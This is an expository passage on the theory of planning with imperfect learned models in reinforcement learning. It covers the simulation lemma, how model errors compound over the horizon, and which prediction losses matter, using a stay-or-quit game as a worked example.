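# Planning with imperfect models in reinforcement learning: error bounds, the planning horizon and the choice of abstraction

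## Planning with a learned model of an environment

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from experience which actions bring the most reward over time. One approach is to first learn a model of the environment, which estimates what each action leads to. The agent then plans by computing, without further contact with the environment, the behaviour that earns the most reward in the model. The model is nearly always partly wrong, either because the agent has seen too little or because the model's form is too simple for the environment. A plan that is best in the model may therefore do worse than expected in the environment.

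Nan Jiang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and various co-authors developed a good part of the theory of how much worse plans get when the model is imperfect. The theory uses fairly few terms, and a game with a single decision is enough to introduce most of them.

### Decision problems and the value of a policy

In each round of the game a player either stays or quits. Staying pays $4, after which the game goes on with probability 2/3 and otherwise ends. Quitting pays $9 and ends the game at once. (The game is a variant of one in Stanford CS221's *MDPs*, a set of course slides.)

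Such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (here "in" and "end"), actions (stay and quit), the probabilities of each next state after each action, the rewards, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's present value by γ. If γ is 0.9, the $4 from a second round of staying is worth $3.60 now, and the $4 from a third round is worth $3.24.

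A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards from a given starting state. Always quitting has a value of 9. A player who always stays earns 4 and then, with probability 2/3, is back in the same position one step later. The value V of always staying therefore satisfies V = 4 + 0.9 × (2/3) × V, which gives V = 10, so always staying is the optimal policy.

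If rewards lie between 0 and some largest reward Rmax, no policy can have a value above Rmax/(1−γ), the value of collecting Rmax at every step forever. In the game this ceiling is 9/(1−0.9) = 90, far above the 10 that the best policy earns, because the game soon ends. Researchers would call a guarantee that some plan loses at most $90 in this game vacuous, because the ceiling already ensures that for every plan.

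The quantity 1/(1−γ) is also called the effective horizon. It is roughly the number of future steps that matter, which is ten when γ is 0.9 and a hundred when γ is 0.99. Rewards beyond this horizon still count, but less and less with distance. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook draft by Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), an agent walks to a goal and receives its only reward, 1, on arrival, so a goal d steps away is worth γ to the power d. When γ is 0.9, a goal ten steps away is worth about 0.35, and one fifty steps away about 0.005. Other work drops discounting and fixes the number of steps at H. Kevin Jamieson of the University of Washington notes that this fixed-length version is often more convenient for proofs.

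### Learning the model and trusting it

Suppose now that the player knows the payoffs and knows that quitting ends the game, but doesn't know how likely the game is to continue after a stay. In a log of seven earlier stays, the game continued after four and ended after three. The simplest estimate of a transition probability is the number of times an action in a state led to a given next state, divided by the number of times that action was taken in that state. This gives 4/7 for continuing and 3/7 for ending. When there are too many states for a table of counts, a fitted function such as a neural network replaces the table and is trained to make the observed transitions as probable as possible.

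Certainty equivalence means following the policy that would be optimal if the estimated model were exactly true. In the estimated model, always staying is worth 4/(1 − 0.9 × 4/7), or about 8.24, while quitting is worth 9. The certainty-equivalent player therefore quits, even though staying is better in the true environment.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, traces the method of learning a model and then planning with it to the dynamic programming literature of the 1950s. The textbook uses this method as the baseline for every problem in its reinforcement learning chapter, on the grounds that it is simple and usually competitive. One objection in a 1996 survey titled *Reinforcement Learning* is that the method arbitrarily divides an agent's life into a learning phase and an acting phase, so a good policy can become bad unnoticed if the environment changes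 after the learning phase. An agent can avoid this division by re-estimating the model as data arrive and replanning at every step, which takes more computation.

Plain certainty equivalence also ignores how much data an estimate is based on, and continual updating doesn't fix this. The player would have made the same calculation if the 4/7 had come from seven million rounds. Much of the later theory is about how to address this weakness.

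### Value error and planning loss

There are two ways to describe how badly the model has served the player, and they give different numbers.

The value error is the difference between a policy's value in the true game and its value in the model. Always staying is worth 10 in the true game and 8.24 in the model, so its value error is 1.76. The planning loss is how much less the planned policy earns than the optimal policy in the true game. The optimal policy earns 10 and the planned policy earns 9, so the loss is 1. *Approximate Planning*, a set of lecture notes, also distinguishes comparing a policy across two MDPs from comparing two policies within a single MDP. The exact definitions vary a little. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) uses the largest planning loss over all starting states, while other authors average over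 starting states.

A value error causes a planning loss only if it changes the player's choice, and the size of the loss is how much worse the new choice is. If quitting paid $8 instead of $9, staying would still look better in the model (8.24 against 8), so the player would stay and the planning loss would be zero, even though the value error would still be 1.76. If quitting paid $8.30, the same error would lead the player to quit and lose $1.70.

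The player cannot calculate either number, because both require the true probabilities. Theorists therefore start from bounds on the model's error and derive bounds on the loss.

### Measuring how wrong a model is

The usual starting point is the L1 error, the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. For a stay, the model's probabilities are 4/7 and 3/7, while the true ones are 2/3 and 1/3. Each entry is off by 2/21, so the L1 error is 4/21, or about 0.19. Total variation is half of that, about 0.095. Papers use both, so constants in otherwise identical results can differ by a factor of two. The simulation lemma uses the L1 error to bound the value error.

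Part of this error, called estimation error, shrinks with more data. According to *Model-based RL*, a set of lecture slides, the L1 error of a count-based estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples for each state and action, so four times as many rounds would about halve it. Approximation error remains even with unlimited data, because the model cannot represent the environment exactly. For example, the game might use one die in odd rounds and another in even rounds, with different chances of going on. A model with a single state called "in" can store only one chance for both, so it would learn an average no matter how many rounds were logged. Merging odd and even rounds in this way is a small case of state abstraction, a map that treats each group of states as one state.

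Where the errors occur also matters. A policy's occupancy is how often it visits each state-action pair, usually with later visits discounted. If the player always stays, they are still in the game after t rounds with probability (2/3)^t, and the discounted visits sum to 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, which is 2.5. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, multiply such sums by 1−γ so that the occupancies of all pairs add up to 1. Staying then has an occupancy of 0.25, and the other 0.75 belongs to the time after the game ends, which is treated as a state with zero reward forever. The *Approximate Planning* notes omit the factor, another difference that is easy to miss when comparing formulas.

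Coverage is how well the data represent the pairs that the policy of interest visits. Jiang and Xie's basic measure divides the policy's occupancy of each pair by that pair's share of the data and takes the largest ratio. Suppose the log came from someone who tossed a coin each round to decide whether to stay, and each pair's share of the data is in proportion to that person's occupancy of it. Staying then has a share of about 0.071, and the ratio is 3.5 for the policy of always staying and 1.4 for always quitting. Both ratios are modest, so the log is somewhat useful for judging either policy.

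Logs are often worse than this. In the Stanford CS221 version of the game, the data come from a player who always stays, so the slides show question marks for the reward and next state after quitting. The ratio for any policy that quits is then infinite, and a longer log from the same player does not help. A state with only a few visits can be more misleading than one with none. Jamieson's *Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes a state whose noisy estimates happen to suggest a high reward, so the planned policy goes directly to it.

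### What model-based and model-free methods learn

A model-based method learns to predict what happens next and uses those predictions to decide what to do. A model-free method learns the values of actions, or the policy itself, directly from experience. In the game, Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, would keep one estimate of the value of staying and another of the value of quitting. After a stay that pays $4 and leaves the player in, it would move the estimate for staying part of the way towards 4 plus 0.9 times the larger of the two estimates. It would do this without storing the probability that the game continues.

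With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a table of action values has 10,000 entries and a full table of transition probabilities has 10 million. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies an algorithm as model-free if it needs substantially less memory than storing the full model would.

One benefit of the extra memory is flexibility. If the payoff for quitting rises to $12 tomorrow, a model-based player can plan again from the same estimate of 4/7, whereas a Q-learner has to play more to update its value for staying, which reflects the old payoff. According to the *Model-based RL* slides, the model is also much easier to learn than the value function in some problems. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) states that model-free methods reach strong final performance in continuous control tasks but need many interactions, while a model lets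 the agent learn more from each interaction.

Many systems combine model-based and model-free methods. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, separates methods that plan in a learned model from methods that use the model to speed up model-free policy learning. PlaNet, which learns a compressed model from images and searches for actions inside it, belongs to the first group. Dreamer learns a similar model but trains a policy and a value function on trajectories simulated in it, much as a model-free method trains on real experience.

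### Evaluation horizon, planning horizon and rollout length

The word "horizon" covers several settings that an engineer can change separately, or in one case cannot change at all.

People judge a policy over the evaluation horizon, which is part of the problem, like the 0.9 in the game. The planner uses the planning horizon, which its designer may make shorter. Jiang and colleagues give each horizon its own discount factor. If the player plans with γ at 0.5, staying seems worth only 6, even with exactly the right probabilities. The player therefore quits, which loses a dollar by the original standard of 0.9. With a perfect model, a shorter planning horizon can save computation but cannot improve the policy. It is less obvious whether this holds when the model is estimated.

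Rollout length is the number of consecutive steps an agent simulates in the model before it starts again from a real state. It comes up mostly in the mixed systems. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes Dyna, an early design that alternates real interaction with simulated experience and learns from both. It also describes Model-Based Policy Optimization, which keeps its rollouts short so that the policy has less chance to exploit the model's errors. Rollout length is different from the planning horizon. An agent that simulates only five steps at a time can still feed those steps into a value function that counts rewards a hundred steps away, so evidence for short rollouts is not evidence for a short planning horizon.

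### Questions about imperfect models

Seven rounds of data cost the player a dollar. In a problem with thousands of states and a horizon of hundreds of steps, how quickly do small errors in one-step predictions add up, and which of them affect the final choice? When does planning less far ahead give a better policy, and in what kinds of problem does it at least lose little value? How long should simulated rollouts be? How finely should an agent with limited data describe its states? Can a ready-made simulator that is wrong in a few places still reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs? A planner searches for high predicted value, so it tends to find the places where the model overestimates value. How much data does it take to limit the effects of model error as the horizon grows, and when would the agent have done better to learn values or a policy directly?

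## How small model errors grow over the planning horizon

In the stay-or-quit game, a model that was off by 2/21 in one probability had a value error of $1.76. The simulation lemma gives a general bound on the value error that one-step errors like this can cause. Kearns and Singh proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), for an algorithm that explores an unknown environment. The algorithm treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough, and it plans in a model of the known states. Kearns and Singh used the lemma to work out how accurate the estimates in a known state must be.

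Their version concerns paths of T steps in an MDP with N states. If every reward and transition probability in the model is within roughly (ε/(N·T·G))² of the truth, where G is the largest return possible in T steps, then the model's value for every policy is within ε of the true value. Their proof sets aside all paths that cross a very improbable transition, because such paths contribute little to the value in either MDP. On the remaining paths, a small absolute error in a probability is also a small percentage error, and the total error remains small after compounding over T steps. The required accuracy therefore tightens polynomially with the horizon rather than exponentially.

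A condition on whole distributions soon replaced the condition on each separate probability. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), Lobel and Parr credit Kakade and colleagues with making this change in 2003.

### The usual form of the lemma and its proof

Take an environment and a model with the same states, actions and discount factor, and with rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the model's largest error in expected reward and ε_T its largest L1 error in a next-state distribution. Then for every policy and every starting state,

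value error ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²).

The usual proof starts from the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The calculation V = 4 + 0.9 × (2/3) × V in the game was an example. Subtracting the equation for the model from the equation for the environment shows that the value error at a state has three sources.

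One is the error in the immediate reward, which is at most ε_R. Another is that the model weighs the possible next states by the wrong probabilities. An L1 error of ε_T means that the model has moved ε_T/2 of the probability from some next states to others. At worst it has moved that probability from a state worth 1/(1−γ), the largest possible value, to a state worth nothing, so this source adds at most γε_T/(2(1−γ)). The last source is the value error that already exists at the next state, multiplied by γ. If D is the largest value error at any state, then

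D ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γD.

Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives the lemma.

Transition errors can be multiplied by two factors of 1/(1−γ). If the model assigns probability to the wrong next state, the error can affect all later rewards, which are worth up to 1/(1−γ) when each reward lies between 0 and 1. The model can also repeat the error at every step, and the discounted steps sum to another 1/(1−γ). Reward errors pick up only this second factor, because a wrong reward changes the value of one step without changing the agent's later path.

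The same growth is easier to see with a fixed number of steps H and no discounting. An error in the first transition can affect H−1 later rewards, an error in the second can affect H−2, and so on, for a total of H(H−1)/2. If the model misplaces ε_T/2 of the probability at each transition, the bound is Hε_R + H(H−1)ε_T/4. For 100 steps and an ε_T of 0.02, the transition term alone allows an error of 49.5 when the largest possible value is 100. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives the same bound in terms of total variation.

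Constants differ between sources. *Approximate Planning* and the *Model-based RL* slides omit the factor of one half, which arises because values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ) and only differences within this range matter. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) keeps the half and allows any maximum reward Rmax, which multiplies the transition term by Rmax.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the argument to policies that depend on everything the agent has seen so far. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) covers undiscounted problems in which the agent incurs a cost at every step until it reaches a goal. The error scales inversely with the smallest step cost, which must be positive. That cost limits how many steps a policy with a limited total cost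 can take, so it limits the horizon much as 1−γ does. The lemma in *On Training in Imagination* (2026) measures one-step error by the distance between the predicted and actual next states, which requires smoothness conditions.

### Weighting errors by how often they matter

The lemma charges for the model's largest error as if the policy met it at every step. An exact version weights each error by the policy's occupancy instead. The *Model-based RL* slides derive it by a slightly different split at the starting state. The one-step error now weighs the model's own values by the true and the estimated probabilities, and what remains is the value error one real step later. Repeating the split along the real trajectory gives

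model value − true value = γ/(1−γ) × the average one-step error,

where the one-step error at a state-action pair is the model's expected next value minus what that expectation would be under the true probabilities, and the average uses the policy's normalized occupancy in the environment.

This can be calculated by hand for the policy of always staying in the game. The model's probability of continuing is 2/21 too low, and its value for being in the game is 8.24, so the one-step error is −0.784. Staying has an occupancy of 0.25. Multiplying 9 by 0.25 and by −0.784 gives −1.76, which equals the value error found earlier.

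Jamieson writes this identity in matrix form with the model and the real environment swapped, as Q − Q̂ = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V. Q and Q̂ hold the true and modelled values of taking each action and then following the policy, and P and P̂ hold the true and modelled transition probabilities. (In the inverse, P̂ also includes the policy's choice of the next action.) The factor (P − P̂)V is the one-step error measured with the true values V, and the inverse matrix adds up discounted visits in the model. Both versions are exact. The one with real visits is useful when there is a log of real experience, because the log gives some information about where a policy goes and the values it needs can be computed from the model.

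Replacing the one-step error in the identity with an L1 error gives a bound on the value error. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) states this bound as Vmax/(1−γ) times the average L1 error under the policy's occupancy, where Vmax is the largest possible value. The paper omits the factors γ and 1/2, which are included here to make the comparison with the worst-case lemma fair. In the game, where the largest reward is $9, the worst-case lemma allows a value error of $77. Weighting by occupancy lowers this limit to $19, because the policy spends only a quarter of its discounted time where the model is wrong. The lower limit is still about eleven times the actual error.

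The worst-case error grows quadratically with the horizon in absolute terms, but linearly as a share of the largest possible value, Vmax, because Vmax = Rmax/(1−γ) also grows with the horizon. Jiang therefore calls the growth linear, while the slides write the same bound with 1/(1−γ)². For example, with ε_T = 0.002 and no reward error, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the bound from 0.09 to 9.9, a factor of 110. Vmax rises from 10 to 100, so the bound as a share of Vmax rises from 0.9% to 9.9%, a factor of 11. The quadratic rate is relevant when the predicted value must be right to within a fixed amount, and the linear rate when the tolerance is a percentage of Vmax, such as 10%. Jiang argues that methods that learn from one-step transitions cannot in general do better than linear growth.

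### Why planning loss is at most twice the worst value error

The lemma limits only the value error, but a short detour through the model turns it into a limit on the planning loss. That loss equals the sum of

- the optimal policy's true value minus its value in the model,
- the optimal policy's value in the model minus the planned policy's value in the model,
- the planned policy's value in the model minus its true value.

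The middle line is never positive, because the planner chose the policy with the highest value in the model. The other two lines are value errors, so the loss is at most twice the worst value error. In the game, the three lines are 10 − 8.24 = 1.76, 8.24 − 9 = −0.76 and 9 − 9 = 0, which sum to the planning loss of $1.

In general, the factor of two cannot be smaller. *Dual-Frontier* gives a one-step example with two actions whose true rewards are 2β and 0. The model assigns both a reward of β, so it undervalues the first action by β and overvalues the second by β. If the planner breaks the tie in favour of the second action, it loses 2β, the sum of the two errors.

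By the same argument, if the planner does not fully solve the model, *Approximate Planning* adds to the bound the gap between the optimal value in the model and the planned policy's value there. It also follows that, with occupancy weights, the model has to be accurate only where the optimal policy and the planned policy go. This weaker requirement is hard to use because nobody knows the optimal policy in advance, and the planned policy depends on the model's errors.

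### Misplacing the same probability again and again

The Bellman proof overcounts model error, and the excess grows with the horizon. Suppose that ε_T is 0.02, so the model can misplace 1% of the probability at each step. The recursion adds a new 1% every time, even if that probability was already misplaced. The total reaches 100% after 100 steps and 200% after 200 steps, although at most 100% can be misplaced. This matters when γ is 0.99, because the rewards after step 100 still make up 37% of the largest possible value. Lobel and Parr identified this overcounting as the reason the classic bound becomes vacuous at large discount factors, in particular when ε_T is larger than 1−γ.

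A crude repair is to cap the error bound at 1, the largest possible total variation. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) does this for an agent that simulates H steps and then scores the state it reaches. If the one-step total variation is at most ε, the total variation after H steps is at most min(Hε, 1). With ε = 0.01, the bound reaches 1 at step 100, so it allows the model to be completely wrong from then on.

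Lobel and Parr did better by tracking what the two MDPs still have in common. The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. For a stay in the game, the overlap is 4/7 + 1/3 = 19/21. The overlap equals 1 minus half the L1 distance, so the condition on the model means that the two MDPs share at least 1 − ε_T/2 of each next-state distribution.

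When the same policy starts in the same state in both MDPs, the overlap is initially 1. At each step, at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the shared probability stays shared, and probability that had diverged may overlap again, which only increases the total. After t steps the overlap is therefore at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. With 1% misplaced per step, at least 36.6% is still shared after 100 steps, whereas the crude cap guarantees no overlap. Lobel and Parr note that a 2016 paper by Jiang, Singh and Tewari on shallow planning had used similar techniques for another purpose.

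What remains is to turn overlap into value. Let m be the overlap at some step. Over the shared part, the rewards in the two MDPs differ by at most ε_R. Over the rest, the better MDP pays at most 1 and the worse one at least 0. The expected rewards at that step can therefore differ by at most (1 − m) + mε_R, which is 1 − (1 − ε_R)m. Putting in the lower limit for m and adding up the discounted steps gives

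value error ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)).

No bound based on the same information can be lower, because a two-state example reaches this one exactly. In the true environment, state A gives a reward of 1 per step and always leads back to itself, so its value is 1/(1−γ). State B gives a reward of 0 and also always leads back to itself. In the model, A gives a reward of 1 − ε_R, and each step from A has probability ε_T/2 of leading to B. The model's value for A is therefore (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)), and the difference between the two values of A equals the bound.

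Discounting at 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance at each step that the rewards stop. In this example, a model error of ε_T = 0.02 adds another 1% chance per step, so the expected run of rewards drops from 100 steps to about 50.

With ε_R = 0, the two bounds compare as follows.

| γ | ε_T | Largest possible value | Classic bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
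| 0.99 | 0.002 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The new bound is barely tighter than the classic one when model errors are small. Lobel and Parr show that the classic bound is the best linear approximation to theirs as the errors approach zero, so it already had the right growth rate for small errors. Something similar is true with a fixed number of steps, H. *Dual-Frontier* describes a chain of rewards in which the model assigns a small probability to dropping out at each transition, and the value error grows with H(H−1)/2 to leading order. For 100 steps and a 1% chance of dropping out, the exact error is 36.6, while the classic bound gives 49.5.

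The gain is also smaller for planning than the table suggests. Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is tight for value error, and for planning loss they double it. At γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.02, the doubled bound is 99.5 out of 100. The designer of such a planner has learned something about how far to trust the model's estimate for a given policy and next to nothing about how good the planned policy will be. (The safe planning horizon that follows from the tight bound belongs with the question of how planners exploit errors.)

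*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr for the view that the horizon dependence of such bounds is structurally tight, so improvements must come from what the model is trained to predict. That is fair if the only information is a limit on the one-step error. The overlap argument still improves on the classic formula by a factor of two, ten or more at large discount factors.

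The overlap argument also gives a tighter bound for agents that plan with options. An option is a small policy that the agent follows until a stopping condition is met, so one choice covers several steps. Abel and colleagues showed in 2020 that replacing ideal options with approximate ones reduces value by at most (ε_R + |S|ε_T)/(1−γ)² when rewards are at most 1, where |S| is the number of states and ε_T bounds the error in each entry of the option's discounted transition table. Lobel and Parr lower this bound to 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ+(|S|−1)ε_T). With 101 states, γ = 0.99, exact rewards and an error of 0.0001 per entry, the bound falls from 101, which is vacuous, to 50.

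### Why the error is often far below the worst case

The tight bound is reached only when several things go wrong together. In the two-state example, the model makes its largest error at every step the policy takes, always towards the worse state. The wrongly predicted state gives no reward, while the true one gives the maximum. The agent also cannot return from the worse state, so one wrong transition loses all later rewards.

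Most problems are less sensitive to model errors. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, compared the classic bound with the actual error in a small engine-replacement problem. An engine has either low or high mileage, and at each step its owner keeps or replaces it. The only random transition occurs when the owner keeps a low-mileage engine, which stays at low mileage about half the time. Rawat estimated the transition probabilities 200 times at each of eight sample sizes, ranging from 25 to 5,000 samples per state-action pair.

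With 25 samples, the average value error was 0.50, while the bound averaged 14.0, more than the largest possible value of 10. With 5,000 samples, the figures were 0.036 and 1.02. The bound was about 28 times the average error with both sample sizes. Part of this gap exists only because Rawat used the version of the bound without the factor of one half. Putting his average L1 errors into the Lobel–Parr formula gives bounds of about 4.1 and 0.48, which are still about 8 and 13 times the measured errors.

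The structure of the problem explains much of the remaining gap between the value error and its bound. The best policy keeps a low-mileage engine and replaces a high-mileage one. If the model wrongly moves an engine to high mileage, the policy replaces it at the next step and returns it to low mileage, so the mistake costs about one early replacement instead of affecting the whole future. The planned policy was optimal for all 1,600 fitted models, so the planning loss was always zero. This is one tiny problem with a single uncertain probability, and the factor of 28 may not hold elsewhere. But it shows that value error and planning loss can fall far below their bounds even when the model's training wasn't chosen to suit the task.

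More generally, confusing two next states does no harm if they have the same value. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) therefore measures model error by how much a wrong transition changes the value of what follows. The L1 error ignores these values, so every bound that uses it has to allow for the model confusing the best state with the worst.

The effect of a model error therefore depends partly on how much the values of the possible next states vary. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the means of two distributions on the range from 0 to 1 differ by at most 6σh + 8h², where σ is the standard deviation of one of them and h is their Hellinger distance, another measure of how different two distributions are. If h is 0.01, this limit is about 0.031 when σ is at its maximum of 0.5, and 0.0014 when σ is 0.01. When all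 likely next states have nearly the same value, σ is close to 0, so the term proportional to h almost vanishes and leaves only the much smaller squared term.

When the total reward has a fixed range, this variation cannot be large at every step of a long horizon. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) uses an identity from earlier work by Jin and colleagues. Under a fixed policy, the expected variances of the next state's value sum over all steps to the variance of the total reward. If the total reward always lies between 0 and 1, that variance is at most 1/4, however many steps the task takes. This limit does not apply to the two-state example in the units used above, because the total reward at stake there grows with every step added to the horizon.

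## Which prediction errors matter for planning

Practitioners often report that a learned model's predictions go badly wrong within a few steps, and that errors compound far more severely than in model-free methods. This is surprising given the simulation lemma, whose bound, as a share of the largest possible value, grows only linearly with the horizon. Jiang described this puzzle in a 2024 note and argued that common training methods reduce different errors from those in the lemma.

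### What the lemma needs and what training delivers

The lemma requires a small total variation on the state-action pairs that the policy visits. Total variation is hard to minimise directly, so theorists usually assume that the model is fitted by maximum likelihood, which picks the model that makes the logged transitions most probable. If the true model is among the candidates and there are enough data, this leads to a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true and the modelled probability of what happens next. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation to at most √(KL/2). Good coverage extends the result from the pairs in the data to the pairs that the policy visits.

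For the stay action in the stay-or-quit game, the KL divergence is about 0.0190, so the total variation is at most 0.0975 by Pinsker's inequality. The actual total variation is 0.0952.

Many deep reinforcement learning systems train their models to predict a single next state by minimising the squared distance to the observed state, rather than by maximum likelihood. If a robot moves to 5.00 metres and the model predicts 5.01, the squared error is only 0.0001. But the total variation is 1, the largest possible, because the predicted and actual distributions put all their probability on different points, so the lemma's bound is vacuous.

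Random transitions cause a further problem. If a programmer codes "in" as 1 and "end" as 0, the prediction with the lowest squared error after a stay is 2/3, which is not a state of the game. On Jiang's account, the problem therefore arises before any errors compound, because the one-step error is already large in the sense used in the theory.

### Impossible states

As evidence, Jiang points to models that predict states the environment could never produce. Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example from a game called Shooter. The agent moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets. Each bullet fired gives a reward of -1 and each hit gives 10, plus another 10 if the bullet is in the same column as the target's bullseye. The bullseyes move back and forth across the targets. Talvitie's model predicts each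 pixel from the current image alone, so it cannot predict which way a bullseye in the middle of a target will move next. It can predict everything else perfectly.

This flaw matters even though the agent can earn plenty without hitting bullseyes. Suppose the model gives the left and right positions a probability of one half each and samples them separately. It will then draw two bullseyes or none half of the time. Such an image is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's next predictions are uninformed and add more errors. Within a few steps, the model predicts that the targets will disappear. This makes it useless for planning, even though no model of the same form has a lower one-step error.

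Talvitie also describes a model of the same form that makes the same mistakes on real images but predicts sensibly from impossible ones. The targets survive in its predictions, and an agent can plan with it. The usual one-step error is the same for both models because it is measured only on real images.

Shooter supports only part of Jiang's explanation. The model there is probabilistic, and it fails because no model of its form can represent the true dynamics, not because of a squared-distance loss. Either problem can leave a large total variation distance between the model's predictions and the true dynamics.

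Talvitie's remedy is to run the environment and the model side by side with the same actions, and to train the model to predict the next real state from its own simulated state, so that it learns to recover from its mistakes. He proves that the error of these predictions gives a tighter bound on the value error than the usual one-step error does, provided that the environment is deterministic and the rollout policy's actions do not depend on the state.

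The method can fail when the environment is random. Suppose a fair coin is flipped once and then stays as it landed. Half of the time, the flip in a perfect model differs from the flip in the environment. If the coin lands heads in the environment and tails in the model, the model keeps predicting tails, and training penalises it for being wrong. Talvitie notes that this problem affects any method that compares sampled rollouts from the model with those from the environment.

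### When a small distance is enough

Squared distance does work in some problems, and Jiang's explanation is smoothness. A value function is Lipschitz with constant L if the values of any two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. If the policy's value function in the model has this property, a prediction that is a distance d from the truth changes the next value by at most Ld, even if the total variation is 1. The exact version of the simulation lemma then gives

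value error ≤ γ/(1−γ) × L × the average distance between predicted and true next states.

If the robot's predictions are always off by 1 centimetre, L is 10 per metre and γ is 0.9, the value error is at most 0.9. But if a cliff edge lies between 5.00 and 5.01 metres, L must be large and the guarantee is useless. The condition applies to the model's value function, which the designer can inspect, rather than the environment's unknown one.

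Linear control problems with quadratic costs satisfy both sets of conditions. With Gaussian noise of known size, minimising squared error is the same as maximising likelihood. The value functions are quadratic in the state, so they are smooth.

For random transitions, the corresponding measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Total variation counts only how much probability is in the wrong place, not how far away it is. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, bound the error after several steps. Suppose each one-step prediction has a Wasserstein error of at most Δ, and one step of the model increases the distance between two states by at most a factor K. Each new step stretches the existing error by K and adds Δ, so after n steps the error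 is at most

Δ(1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)).

With Δ at 1 centimetre, the limit on the prediction error after 20 steps is about 5 centimetres if K is 0.8, 20 centimetres if K is 1, and 1.87 metres if K is 1.2. Errors can therefore compound exponentially in systems that amplify small differences. Rawat gives γK < 1 as the condition for the resulting bound on the value error to stay finite, which means K below 1.11 when γ is 0.9. When the condition fails, the bound diverges. Rawat writes that planning itself diverges, but with bounded rewards the actual value error stays finite, and the planner may still do well.

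The guarantee improves if the dynamics bring states closer together. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a bound for smooth rewards that is proportional to 1/((1−γ)(1−γη)), where η is a stretch factor like K for the model under the chosen policy. With γ at 0.99 and η at 0.9, the second factor is about 9, compared with 100 when η is 1. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists limiting the model's Lipschitz constant among the ways to reduce compounding. However, if the real system amplifies differences between states, a model that is forced to be stable cannot be accurate.

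### Training an encoder and a model together

When each state is an image, many systems use an encoder to compress it into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and then predict only the next latent state. Under a bisimulation, an exact form of state merging, the latent state is enough to predict both the reward and the next latent state. To compute the corresponding bisimulation loss, the system encodes both states in every logged transition. Minimizing this loss trains the encoder and the latent model together to maximize the probability that the latent model assigns to the encoded next state.

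The encoder also determines what the model has to predict, so it can lower the loss by discarding information that is hard to predict. Suppose a hiker sees a forecast that is equally likely to be sunny or rainy and is right 90% of the time. A hike is worth 1 in sun and 0 in rain, and staying at home is worth 0.6. The best policy is to hike only after a sunny forecast, which earns 0.75 on average. If the encoder discards the forecast, a hike seems worth 0.5, so the hiker always stays at home and earns 0.6.

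An encoder that discards the forecast can still represent every immediate reward, because seeing a forecast gives no reward. On a logged hike, the encoder that keeps the forecast has an expected loss of 0.69 for predicting the forecast and 0.33 for predicting the weather from it, a total of 1.02. The encoder that discards the forecast has nothing to predict at first, and then has an expected loss of 0.69 for predicting the weather. The worse encoder therefore has the lower expected loss, and more data would not change this.

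A fair comparison would subtract the loss that remains even for the best possible predictor of the same latent states from the full original state. That would leave 0 for the good encoder and 0.37 for the bad one. But this unavoidable loss is unknown and changes with the encoder. Jiang identifies this as a variant of the double-sampling problem, a long-standing difficulty in learning value functions. Measuring the unavoidable loss directly would require several independent next states from exactly the same state and action, and a log usually contains only one.

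Jiang expects the loss to work when the true latent dynamics are deterministic, because a good encoder can then bring it close to zero. Many recent latent models are deterministic. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes one that instead predicts a probability distribution over latent states. This can represent several possible outcomes without averaging them, but by Jiang's argument, this alone does not remove the incentive to discard information that is hard to predict.

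### Matching values instead of states

Another approach is to train the model directly to predict the expected value of the next state, which the planner uses. In 2017 Farahmand and colleagues proposed a value-aware loss. For each state-action pair, it measures the largest difference, over a set of candidate value functions, between the expected next value under the model and the true expectation. This is the one-step error from the exact simulation lemma, with the worst candidate in place of the unknown value function.

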